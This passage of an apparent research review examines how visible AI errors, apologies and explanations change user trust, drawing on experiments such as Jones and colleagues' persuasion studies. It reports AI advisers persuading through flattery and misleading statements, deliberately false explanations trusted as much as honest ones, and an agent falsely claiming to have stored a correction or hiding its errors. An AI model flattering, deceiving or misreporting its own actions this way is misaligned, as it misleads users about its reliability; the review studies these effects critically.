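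Researchers should measure trust before the error, after it and again after the explanation. Suppose average trust in the agent falls from 5.2 to 3.9 among participants in the faithful-explanation group, then rises to 4.6 after the explanation. If trust rises from 3.9 to 4.5 over the same turns in the group without an explanation, the explanation accounts for only 0.1 of the 0.7-point recovery. A single measurement at the end wouldn't show whether trust had recovered or had never fallen. Stopping participants for a long questionnaire might draw their attention to the error, so a reasonable compromise would be to ask one question in the middle and the full set at the start and end.

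The conversation must also be long enough for trust to form before the error and to recover afterwards. Jones and colleagues used four conversations to give the assistant a track record and a fifth to test whether people still followed it. A study of moves might include four sound moves, then the error and its explanation, then five more sound moves before the last measurement. Raees and Papangelis note that few studies track how reliance develops over time.

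Such a study would need more than 700 people. If trust ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2, researchers need about 90 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a half-point difference, and four kinds of explanation and two kinds of error make eight groups. Each participant should finish by predicting the agent's next move in a new conversation. If people given the faithful explanation predict no better than those given the unfaithful one, the faithful explanation has not helped them understand the agent, even if they trust it more.

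## How visible errors change trust

An agent's mistakes can lower a user's trust only if the user notices them or learns of them later. Jones and colleagues tested how much this matters by telling some participants the right answer after each conversation and leaving others to judge for themselves.

### Following an assistant that is always wrong

In each of their four experiments, participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be if shrunk to the same size. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, that answer was right every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, the adviser always argued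 against the participant's answer.

In three of the experiments, the language model GPT-4.5 advised students. In the first, 123 students received ground-truth feedback after every conversation, and in the second, 128 students received none. In both, the final question was one the student felt unsure about. The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to feedback or no feedback. It made persuasion harder by ending with the question that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95 per cent on average), so the assistant had to talk students out of a right answer. The table shows how many switched to the assistant's answer in the final conversation.

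| Assistant's earlier advice | Unsure, feedback | Unsure, no feedback | Sure, feedback | Sure, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% | 67% | 38% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% | not tested | not tested |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% | 21% | 48% |

When people got feedback, they relied much less on an assistant that had misled them, but without feedback the assistant's record made no detectable difference. Nearly all the unsure students switched, so a good record could hardly have persuaded more of them. Many of the confident students didn't switch, and a good record didn't persuade more of them either. The gap between 48 and 38 per cent could easily be chance (p = 0.35), so it doesn't show that a bad record makes an assistant more persuasive.

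Feedback did not stop every student from relying on the assistant. After four wrong answers in a row, 61 per cent of unsure students still switched, compared with the 40 per cent or so that the researchers estimated would switch by chance. Students in this group rated the assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7. They may have relied on it despite this low trust because they had even less faith in their own answer.

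The third experiment also tested a message that stated the assistant's answer without any conversation. These messages persuaded 17 per cent of people overall, while conversations persuaded 42 per cent. When people received feedback, a good record raised the messages' success too, from 6 to 25 per cent. People may therefore treat an assistant's record much as they would that of any other signal, without forming a special bond with the assistant by talking to it.

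Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these assistants starts high and is lost rather than gained. In the first conversation of the first experiment, the always-wrong assistant persuaded 56 per cent of the students who disagreed with it. By the fourth conversation, that had fallen to 35 per cent. The always-right assistant's rate rose from 80 to 95 per cent. Much of the evidence fits their conclusion, but a good record may also increase trust. In the fourth experiment, an exploratory comparison that accounted for whether the assistant was arguing for a true answer found a rise from 74 to 90 per cent.

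### Errors that nobody points out

Students without feedback could still partly tell good advice from bad. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, the assistant persuaded 81 per cent of those who disagreed with it when it argued for a true answer, but only 48 per cent when it argued for a false one. Yet the students who had resisted false claims were no warier in the final conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that someone can be sure enough to keep an answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

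Resistance depended on people's initial confidence. Across all four experiments, the researchers estimated that a person who was 50 per cent confident would be almost as easy to persuade of a falsehood as of the truth. At 90 per cent confidence, the truth had an advantage of about 17 percentage points. But confidence was a poor guide to knowledge, since 45 per cent of the answers people gave with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong.

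The conversations also made people much surer of themselves. In the first experiment, average confidence on the final question rose from 21 to 76 per cent, while accuracy went from 51 to 47 per cent. In ordinary use, confidence may instead shift from the user to the system. *Authorship Drift* (2026), a study of people writing with a language model, found that users' trust in the model rose by about 0.11 points per turn on a seven-point scale, while their confidence in their own ability fell by about the same amount.

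People who know a subject well may catch more errors. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study made up mostly of nurses, participants trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones before anyone told them which were which. Their trust fell over one series of cases and held steady over another, so the change depended on which errors they saw. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people who rated their own expertise higher were no harder to persuade, though few of them claimed to be advanced. People who enjoyed effortful thinking were harder to persuade.

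Warning users is not a reliable substitute for feedback. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, telling people to stay sceptical and check every piece of advice improved their decisions in only one of four experiments.

The user with the job offer is in much the same position as the students without feedback. Nobody will tell the user that the question about feelings was a poor choice, or that the agent should have mentioned a rent increase due in six months. If Jones and colleagues' results carry over, several poor moves in a row might not make the user less willing to follow the next one. The results may not carry over completely, because the experiments consisted of five short conversations in a single sitting, about questions in which participants had no stake. People also know more about their own feelings than about the smoothness of the Earth, so they may notice sooner when an agent misjudges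 them.

### What went with persuasion

Jones and colleagues also looked for tactics associated with success. A language model labelled 14 features of the 3,563 conversations, such as flattery, appeals to authority and mathematical arguments. With the other features held constant, the odds that an assistant would persuade someone who disagreed were 1.8 times as high if it flattered them, and 1.6 times as high if it made misleading statements. The result for misleading statements is less certain, because human coders often disagreed about which statements were misleading.

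An assistant might flatter people because they have already started to agree, so the researchers also examined its opening message alone, adjusting for how the participant had begun. The odds of success were 2.5 times as high when that message contained flattery. This makes it more likely that flattery helps, but only an experiment that assigns it at random could establish that. Flattery is evidently not essential, since GPT-5, the model in the fourth experiment, was still very persuasive while flattering people in 8 per cent of conversations, compared with 40 per cent for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

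Praise and reassurance are among the conversational moves a dialogue agent can make. If they increase users' reliance on the agent whether or not its advice is good, a developer can't conclude that a redirection was sound because users followed it more readily right after being praised.

Even participants who realised that the assistant was often wrong couldn't tell why. In the first experiment, those given the always-wrong assistant, which the researchers had instructed to mislead, rated honest mistakes and deliberate deception as almost equally likely (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7). A seller negotiating with an agent like Deng and colleagues' might also struggle to tell whether a bad offer was a mistake or a tactic.

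### Do people forgive machines less than people?

Older research suggests that visible errors do change trust. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm and a human make the same forecasting errors abandoned the algorithm more readily, even when it had done better overall. This became known as algorithm aversion. Later researchers found the opposite, algorithm appreciation, when they gave people identical advice and changed only its label. People gave the advice more weight if they thought it came from an algorithm.

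Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, argue that people prefer an algorithm until they see it fail. In their first experiment, 189 South Korean investors read identical advice and trusted it slightly more when it came from an AI system than from a human expert (4.79 compared with 4.44 out of 7). In their second, 294 people received advice over three rounds, and a single bad recommendation in the second round lowered trust sharply. People who understood finance better reacted more strongly.

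These experiments support each half of the argument separately, but they do not test whether people punish machines more than humans for errors, because the experiment that included an error did not compare AI with human advisers. The error in that experiment was a fund that lost money, which can happen even when the advice was sensible.

Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment comes closer to a direct test. In it, 263 American adults took advice, with feedback, from either GPT-5 or another participant. They ended up agreeing with the language model in 83 per cent of conversations and with the human in 65 per cent, including conversations in which they had agreed from the start. The table covers only disagreements, and its first row comes from the groups whose advisers were right half the time.

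| | Language model | Human |
|---|---|---|
| First conversation, no record yet | 74% | 50% |
| Final conversation, after a mixed record | 55% | 45% |
| Final conversation, after a perfect record | 90% | 51% |

Seeing errors was associated with a drop of 19 points for the language model and 5 for the human. This fits the older finding that people react strongly when a machine fails. But participants did not then prefer the human. A language model that had been wrong half the time was still about as persuasive as a person who had always been right.

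The experiment shows that a fluent, well-informed adviser beats an amateur. It does not show a general preference for machines, and it leaves open how a language model would compare with a human expert. The human advisers were ordinary participants who had to defend whichever answer they were given, and their messages were about a quarter as long as the model's. When assigned a true answer, they made false statements in 35 per cent of conversations, compared with about 5 per cent for the model. About half the time, the people they advised wrongly guessed that they were talking to an AI.

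### Which failures cost the most trust

Agents also fail in ways other than the bad answers discussed so far. Baughan, Mercurio and colleagues (2023), in *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures*, collected 199 real failures from users of assistants such as Siri and Alexa and sorted them into 12 kinds. They then asked 268 people to imagine one failure of each kind and rate, from 0 to 100, their confidence in the assistant's ability and their confidence that it was designed to do what users ask. The table shows six of the 12 kinds.

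| Failure | Example | Ability | Designed to serve users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreads an ambiguous request | Asked the age of the fighter Johnny Walker, it gives the age of the whisky company | 63 | 68 |
| Starts up when nobody has called it | Answers a remark made to a colleague | 58 | 64 |
| Cuts the user off | Multiplies three of four numbers | 49 | 58 |
| Gives false information | States the wrong closing time for a restaurant | 44 | 54 |
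| Ignores a call | Does not respond to a request for a timer | 41 | 47 |
| Keeps listening too long | The user gives up and turns off the lights by hand | 39 | 47 |

Two failures that contained no false statement scored lower than false information. Baughan and colleagues think people mind most when an assistant wastes their time, and least when they can see how the mistake happened. Many users blamed themselves for ambiguous requests. False information did the most harm on a third question, whether the assistant would avoid hurting its users. Participants did not rate the assistant before the failures, so the scores can rank the failures but cannot measure how much each one reduced trust.

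The researchers also asked which tasks people would still give the assistant. On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.3 for playing a song, 2.3 for texting a colleague and 1.6 for transferring money. People would probably be more careful with money even if nothing had gone wrong, so these figures reflect the stakes more than the failures.

The stakes also came up repeatedly in Ryser and colleagues' survey. After experiencing hallucinations, 49 per cent of users reported unchanged trust in language models, 20 per cent a slight loss and 31 per cent a significant one. Many adjusted their trust to the task instead of lowering it for every task. One trusted the model completely when a mistake wouldn't matter, but only 70 to 80 per cent when the answer had to be correct. About half checked answers only in some situations, 38 per cent said they always checked, and 11 per cent said they never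 did.

These reports are probably too flattering. Some people who said they checked everything also admitted to accepting summaries without question. About 14 per cent did not know whether they had ever encountered a hallucination, and an error they missed could not have lowered their trust. A few lost trust during the survey when they saw the researchers' example, which again suggests that pointing out an error affects trust as much as making one does.

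Some faults seem to bother people less than others, even when people know about them. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), 18 per cent of reactions to hallucinations expressed distrust, compared with 9 per cent of reactions to other factual errors. Of the reactions to bias, 40 per cent treated it as minor.

### Bad timing, refusals and changes of subject

The timing of wrong advice can affect how much it damages trust. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* studied a system that checks whether a bottle contains the right drug. When the system wrongly rejected a correct drug, pharmacists lost more trust if they saw its verdict after making their own correct decision than if they saw it before deciding. A coaching agent might also lose more trust if it raised a groundless doubt about the rent after the user had decided to take the job.

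Refusals can also drive people away, even when they contain no false statements. *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes* (2026) cites research in which blunt refusals made users less satisfied and poor error handling led them to abandon the conversation.

There is much less evidence about unwanted changes of subject. Tarvirdians and colleagues found that users often wanted to take the conversation in a different direction from their agent, but did not measure trust. Baughan and colleagues' results suggest that the reaction would depend on how the user interprets the move. Someone who has talked only about money may easily see why the agent asks about feelings, and may forgive the question as they would a misread request. If they have already said that they want to finish with the deposit first, the same question wastes their time and may reduce their trust more than a wrong figure for the rent would.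 An experiment could test this by having the agent ask two groups the same question and varying only what the user has said beforehand.

### How trust recovers on its own

Trust often returns without an apology or explanation. Baughan and colleagues interviewed 12 users of voice assistants, several of whom stopped using the assistant for the task that went wrong but kept it for easier ones. One, whose assistant confused the names of contacts, dialled by hand the next few times and then tried again. Another gave up asking it to find a particular sweater but still used it to shop for groceries. The coaching agent's user has fewer ways to rebuild trust like this. They could go back to asking for facts about the new city, but they can't easily test the agent's judgement on a smaller version of the decision to move.

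Experimental results differ on how fully trust recovers after errors. In *Error recovery in wearable robotic Co-Grasping*, trust in a robotic gripper fell while it made errors that users could recover from, then returned to its original level once the errors stopped. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), people who received no explanation after a robot broke their trust had regained only part of that trust by the end of the experiment. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies, only two of which examined errors. Both found that trust recovered fairly quickly if the system then performed well, but their results conflicted on whether early or late errors did more harm. One also found that trust collapsed when the stakes were high, while users of low-stakes systems often forgave identical errors.

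Errors that a system makes with high confidence may affect trust for longer. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) studied such errors with a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*. Participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated system's answer and its stated confidence. The questions had invented premises, so nobody could know the answers. For each question, participants judged whether the system was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement and then learned the result.

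The system was normally right 70 per cent of the time and more confident when it was right. After ten such questions, one group saw five wrong answers given with 70 to 100 per cent confidence. The system then returned to normal for the remaining 45 questions. This group's bets averaged about 5 cents, compared with 7 cents for people who saw only the normal system. Five right answers with very low confidence also lowered bets, but by less.

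In a further experiment, Dhuliawala and colleagues varied the number of confident errors.

| Confident errors | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgements up to question 40 | Correct judgements after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 cents | 6.8 cents | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2 cents | 6.4 cents | 87% | 88% |
| 5 | 5.4 cents | 5.3 cents | 86% | 90% |
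| 9 | 5.6 cents | 5.8 cents | 72% | 84% |

A single confident error had an effect on bets small enough to be due to chance. After five such errors, bets were still low at the end of the game, although people had become almost as good at judging the system as those who had seen none. The researchers use the bets to measure trust in the system, but participants were betting on their own judgement and could earn money by correctly betting that the system was wrong. The lasting damage may therefore have been to their confidence that they could tell when to believe the system.

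That could also explain why trust in the robotic gripper recovered fully. Its users could see whether each grasp had worked. Players of the betting game could rely only on the stated confidence, which had already misled them.

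## How explanations change trust after an error

After an apparent error, a dialogue agent can use an explanation to show that it was right, admit that it was wrong, or defend a wrong answer that the user hasn't yet recognised as wrong. Researchers have mostly studied these cases separately, and more trust is a good result only in some of them.

### Behaviour that only looks like an error

Nothdurft and colleagues' party-planning experiment, mentioned earlier, tested what happens when a system overrides its users for a good reason. 139 people began planning four parties on a website. The first two rounds went smoothly and ended with a trust questionnaire. In the last two, the system changed people's orders without warning because guests had cancelled. One group was told only that the order had changed, while the others also got either the justification or the transparency explanation.

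| | No explanation | Justification | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quit during the last two rounds | 47% | 33% | 35% |
| Fall in how understandable the system seemed (five-point scale) | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Fall in how reliable the system seemed (five-point scale) | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Both explanations significantly reduced the fall in understandability, and the transparency explanation also reduced the fall in reliability. The two did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show which one to prefer.

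People who quit gave up a five-euro voucher. Each group had only about 30 people by then, so the difference in quitting could easily be due to chance. It still makes the ratings harder to interpret, because only the 59 people who finished gave a second set. If those who quit had lost the most trust, the table understates how much trust fell, especially in the group without explanations.

The system had not made an error here. It had data on the cancellations before the user did, and either explanation revealed this. Trust should recover in such a case because the user has learned that the override made sense.

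*The Impact of Explanation Dialogues on Human-Computer Trust* (Nothdurft, Heinroth and Minker, 2013) found no such benefit in an earlier experiment. Sixty people ran a simulated nuclear power plant with help from a virtual assistant, and faults such as a broken water pump interrupted three of the seven tasks. Among the 48 people with complete data, the faults did not lower trust as the researchers had intended, and there was no significant difference between justifications, transparency explanations and no explanation. The researchers suspect that trust held up because the assistant gave step-by-step instructions for dealing with each fault. If so, practical help can protect trust even without an explanation of what went wrong.

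Lee, Praveena and Mutlu (2024), in *REX*, studied household robots that can't carry out a request and do something else instead. In one story, a user asks the robot to put the groceries on the kitchen counter. Someone else in the household has told it to keep the counter clear because of painting, so it puts the groceries on the table. Online, 162 people each read one of six such stories and judged four versions of the robot's response, in random order.

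| The robot's response | Found the action appropriate | Found the explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing and explains nothing | 24.6% | 13.5% |
| Acts, and names the type of conflict | 47.5% | 58.0% |
| Acts, and gives the reason for the conflict | 67.9% | 83.3% |
| Acts, and gives the reasons for the conflict and for its choice | 76.5% | 93.2% |

Trust followed a similar pattern. It was higher with either of the two detailed explanations than with the brief one, and lowest when the robot did nothing. The type of response accounted for about a third of the variation within each person's trust ratings, a large effect.

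The robot took the same action in the last three rows, so comparing them shows what explaining adds. The first row can't be used for this because the robot neither acted nor explained. More detail made people much more likely to approve of the action. However, each participant saw every version, so they may have noticed differences that a user who gets only one explanation would miss.

Detailed explanations did not make every choice acceptable to participants. In one story, a robot that couldn't walk the dogs opened the back door to let them out, and 65 per cent of participants thought this inappropriate. In another, the robot wasn't allowed to touch the kitchen table, so it cleaned the counter because the user usually did that before dinner. Thirty-seven per cent disapproved, and some were disturbed to learn from the explanation that the robot knew their routine, which they disliked more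 than the change of plan.

Lee and colleagues followed this up with a study of 24 people who met a physical robot. Of the eight who considered safety risks, five thought the robot should not choose an alternative on its own in such cases. They wanted a say before the choice was made, and an explanation afterwards cannot give them that.

### Admitting the error

Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, tested who should correct an agent that really was wrong. They had 120 people chat with Drew, a friendly chatbot that asked about their day and told them that Italian was its favourite cuisine. Drew then made a false health claim, for instance that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, participants got a correction from Drew, from an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry, or from a web page. The table gives average ratings on seven-point scales.

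| Source of the correction | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise | Fall in belief in the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 | 2.79 |
| Dr. Kerry | 4.79 | 4.72 | 3.00 |
| Web page | 4.76 | 4.78 | 2.61 |

All three corrections were about equally effective at correcting people's beliefs. Participants' trust in Drew was about 0.6 standard deviations higher when it corrected itself, a medium-sized effect. In the other groups, some participants came to see Drew's earlier friendliness negatively, and one decided that the friendliness had been hiding an intention to lie.

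Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction left Drew's credibility undamaged. Their experiment can't establish this, because participants rated Drew only at the end and no group talked to a Drew that made no mistake. Trust may have fallen in every group, but less in the one where Drew corrected itself. Some participants who saw Drew correct itself also said their trust had not fully returned.

When Drew corrected itself, it also asked people for their reasoning, presented evidence and invited them to reflect, so they saw it handle a health question competently. In the other groups, Dr. Kerry or the web page supplied the evidence. Drew's higher ratings may therefore be partly due to this competence rather than to admitting the error. To separate the two effects, researchers could have Drew discuss a different health claim equally well while Dr. Kerry corrects the error.

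In one group, people who had told Drew more about themselves also changed their minds more when Drew corrected itself (a correlation of 0.38). The correlation was close to zero in the other two groups. Rapport may have made people take the correction more seriously, although the experiment did not test whether it would make a false correction equally convincing.

A developer who trains a separate model to answer "why?", as suggested earlier, could have it write the explanation for the coaching agent to give. If the model instead speaks as a second character, these results suggest that the agent may lose trust it would have kept by admitting the misjudgement itself.

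The kind of apology an agent adds to a correction also makes a difference. In the preregistered experiment in *Who's Sorry Now*, 162 people read conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake and a fictional user called Alice pointed it out. They then chose one apology from each pair they were shown. A rote apology was just "I'm sorry", an empathic one acknowledged the effect on Alice, and an explanatory one gave the cause of the mistake. All three ended with the same correction.

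| Mistake | Cause given in the explanatory apology | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| States the wrong time for a booking | It hadn't allowed for the time difference | Explanatory, then empathic, then rote |
| Suggests nursing or teaching to Alice, who wants something like engineering | Its training data contain stereotypes about women | Empathic over both others |
| Cites an article that doesn't exist | It generates answers from patterns without checking them | None clear |

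For the invented article, the strongest result was a preference for the explanatory apology over the rote one (p = 0.04). This result misses the stricter threshold of 0.017, which the researchers used because they made three comparisons.

About half of the people who chose an explanatory apology said they valued the explanation. Of those who rejected one, 12 per cent saw it as an excuse or an attempt to shift the blame, and 7 per cent found the chatbot less credible because of it. Participants who cared more about understanding and controlling chatbots were more likely to choose explanations, with the odds rising by about 22 per cent for each extra point on a seven-point scale of this motivation.

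The experiment measured which apology people preferred on Alice's behalf, so it doesn't show how much trust each would restore. The chatbot's second answer was also always right, and Alice always thanked it. In a real conversation, the user may not yet know whether the new answer is better.

### Defending a wrong answer

In all these experiments, people knew that something had gone wrong or at least differently from what they expected. In practice, users often don't know this, and then they receive the explanation together with the error.

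Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions, each with an answer from a supposed AI system called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Theta explained half of its answers and gave links to sources for half, in every combination. The participants never learned which answers were right.

| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
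|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with right answers | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed with wrong answers | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Correct overall | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |

People agreed with wrong answers so often because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Averaged across answers with and without sources, explanations raised agreement with right answers by about 9 percentage points and with wrong answers by about 7. They made people slightly more accurate and much more confident, including when Theta was wrong. Explanations also made people less curious. When a wrong answer had no sources, 65 per cent of people wanted to ask a follow-up question if it had no explanation, but only 28 per cent did if it had one.

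Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one case, the answer was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the explanation put Brazil's population at 213 million out of about 430 million. People were more often correct when they saw such a contradiction than when the explanation was consistent and lacked this clue to the error.

Sources did better, since they raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. About a quarter of the people given links clicked on one, and 45 participants wrote that they had disagreed with Theta because the sources contradicted it. But links can also reassure people who never open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues found that citations increased trust even when they were random, and that trust fell when people checked them.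 In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues studied 20 people using Microsoft's Copilot. Citations made answers seem more trustworthy to the participants, who felt no need to check them.

An agent explaining a conversational move can quote the user instead of citing a web page. The user can easily check "You've asked about the deposit three times" by scrolling up, and has good reason to doubt the explanation if they find only one such question. The quotation proves that the user wrote those words, but not that the words caused the move.

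Users may not notice that a stated cause is false. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine that they were reporters choosing a headline with help from a language model. The model responded in 11 styles, and for some of these the researchers had instructed it to give a deliberately false explanation. When people rated the responses one at a time, their trust did not differ significantly between styles (p = 0.60) and averaged close to 4 out of 5. They ranked the deliberately false explanations below the ordinary ones when they compared responses side by side, but above a response in which the model only claimed to have thought carefully.

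Sharma and colleagues did not check whether the ordinary explanations were faithful, so the ranking compares explanations written with and without an instruction to deceive. People may have ranked the false ones lower because they did not fit the headline well. A user in conversation normally sees only one explanation, so the separate ratings are a better guide than the ranking to what would happen there.

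Palod and colleagues cite both experiments and ask which types of explanation do the most harm. Their participants judged whether an AI's answers to hard exam problems were right and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Of the five groups of 25 people, one saw only the answer. Each of the other four also saw either the model's full written reasoning, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. A different model wrote the arguments after the first had answered.

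| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | False trust | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

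Palod and colleagues' figures only weakly support their conclusion that written reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Compared with showing the answer alone, only the one-sided argument made people accept more wrong answers, and the increase was only about 4 points. The full reasoning didn't change how often people accepted wrong answers, and it led to as many correct judgements as the two-sided arguments. False trust was highest among people who saw no explanation.

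The groups were also small. Each figure for wrong answers comes from about 100 judgements, so the difference between any two groups has a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points, and no two groups differ by that much. The two-sided arguments may well help, but a larger experiment would have to confirm it.

People's feeling that they understood the AI was a poor sign that they knew when to believe it. When asked whether an explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they said yes for 83 per cent of the one-sided arguments, even though a model that had no part in producing the answer wrote them. They said yes for only 56.5 per cent of the full reasoning, which the first model had produced on its way to the answer. When people found the reasoning helpful, they accepted 87 per cent of the answers but judged only 56 per cent correctly. When they didn't, they accepted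 36 per cent and judged 67 per cent correctly.

A coaching agent could still give a two-sided explanation of a move with little effort: "I asked about your feelings because they had come up least. That would be a poor reason if you've already settled how you feel." The second sentence gives a condition that would make the move a mistake, and the user knows whether it holds. The exam participants lacked that kind of knowledge. In one published example, the arguments against a right answer only listed slips that someone might make in the calculation, and most participants could not have checked for them.

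### Should an explanation restore trust?

After a real error, an explanation should restore trust only if it gives the user reason to think the error is unlikely to recur. *AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on apologies by AI systems, similarly describes apologies as giving people information that helps them adjust their trust and expectations, as well as comforting them and reaffirming standards of behaviour.

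A small calculation shows how far this goes. Suppose a user thinks that a coaching agent is equally likely to be a good one, which misjudges 5 per cent of its moves, or a poor one, which misjudges 40 per cent. The user therefore expects it to misjudge 22.5 per cent. Then the agent misjudges a move. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is a poor agent becomes

P(poor | error) = (0.5 × 0.40) / (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.89

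The expected error rate rises to 0.89 × 40 + 0.11 × 5, or about 36 per cent. Suppose a faithful explanation then reveals which kind of agent it is. If the cause was a rare slip, the expected rate drops to 5 per cent and trust should recover completely, but if it was a rule that will misfire again, the rate rises to 40 per cent and trust should fall further. The second outcome is about eight times as likely, so the probability-weighted average of the two rates is still about 36 per cent.

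If a user's initial beliefs about an agent are sound, true explanations of its errors should raise trust after some errors and lower it after others, with no increase on average. If an agent's explanations restore trust nearly every time, they are probably reassuring users more than informing them. But research on algorithm aversion suggests that many people overreact to errors they see, and true explanations could raise these users' trust overall by correcting the overreaction.

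The evidence only partly fits this argument. In *Who's Sorry Now*, the explanatory apology did best for the booking error, which it attributed to a single oversight. It had no clear advantage for the invented article, which it attributed to something the chatbot does every time it answers. The two conversations also differed in the type and seriousness of the mistake, so the comparison is only suggestive. A direct test would keep the mistake the same and vary whether the stated cause is temporary or permanent.

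Sen and Lee cite research on robots in which no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored trust after repeated failures, but robots that showed real improvement ended up with more trust than they had started with. Some of Sen and Lee's own participants trusted Drew more because they took the correction as a sign that it learns from its mistakes. But Drew was following a script, and nothing in the conversation showed that its next health claim would be more accurate.

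An explanation can be useful even when it lowers trust. In the robot stories, 24 per cent of comments on the two detailed explanations said the explanations showed what the robot could and couldn't do, or how to word requests in future. A user who learns that an agent can't detect when a subject is settled may trust it less in general but rely on it more sensibly, by telling it when to drop a subject. If researchers measured only trust, they would judge this explanation a failure.

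### Explaining a misjudged move

None of these experiments had an agent choose the wrong conversational move and then explain its choice. The closest is the party-planning experiment, in which the system also made a decision instead of leaving it to the user. In *Utilising Explanations to Mitigate Robot Conversational Failures*, a position paper without an experiment, Kontogiorgos (2023) says more generally that there is a lack of work on explaining robots' failures, especially to people who don't know how the robots work.

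Suppose the coaching agent asks about feelings and the user replies, "I told you last week that I've settled that." The right explanation depends on what went wrong.

| Actual cause | Faithful explanation | Likely to recur? |
|---|---|---|
| The program sorted last week's message into the wrong category | "I misread that message as being about practical matters." | Rarely, if sorting is usually accurate |
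| The rule counts remarks and ignores whether a subject is settled | "I turn to whatever has come up least, and I don't track what you've settled." | Yes |
| The same rule, but the program can now store an exception | "I don't normally track that. I've now marked your feelings as settled." | Not on this subject |

The first explanation should restore most of the user's trust. The second should restore less, although it tells the user what to watch for. The third combines an admission with a change in what the agent will do, which gives the user a better reason to trust the agent again than an apology would. But it has to be true. A language model can easily write "I've marked that as settled" when the program has nowhere to store it, and the user would find out only when the agent raised the subject again.

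Lee and colleagues' results suggest that explaining a move the user hasn't objected to carries a risk. Detailed reasons made people more likely to approve of the same action, except when they could see the harm, such as dogs running loose. A misjudged question about feelings does no visible harm, so a good explanation may make the user think it was well judged.

The agent also has to recognise when an explanation is needed. Kontogiorgos argues that robots should watch for signs of confusion, such as a puzzled look, rather than wait for someone to ask "why did you do that?" These signs are harder to detect in a text conversation. A user who answers briefly and returns to the deposit may be unhappy with the change of subject or may just have remembered another question about money. The agent would find out more reliably by asking "Would you rather stay with the deposit?" than by giving an explanation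 that assumes the user was annoyed.

The hardest case is a misjudged move that the user can't detect. Suppose the agent later admits that it changed the subject from rent without mentioning an upcoming increase. The user learns of an error they would have missed, so their trust will probably fall, as it did in Jones and colleagues' study when feedback showed participants that they had received bad advice. But the user is better off knowing, because the rent increase may change their decision. A developer who chose between explanations by their effect on trust would keep the version of the agent that doesn't admit the error.
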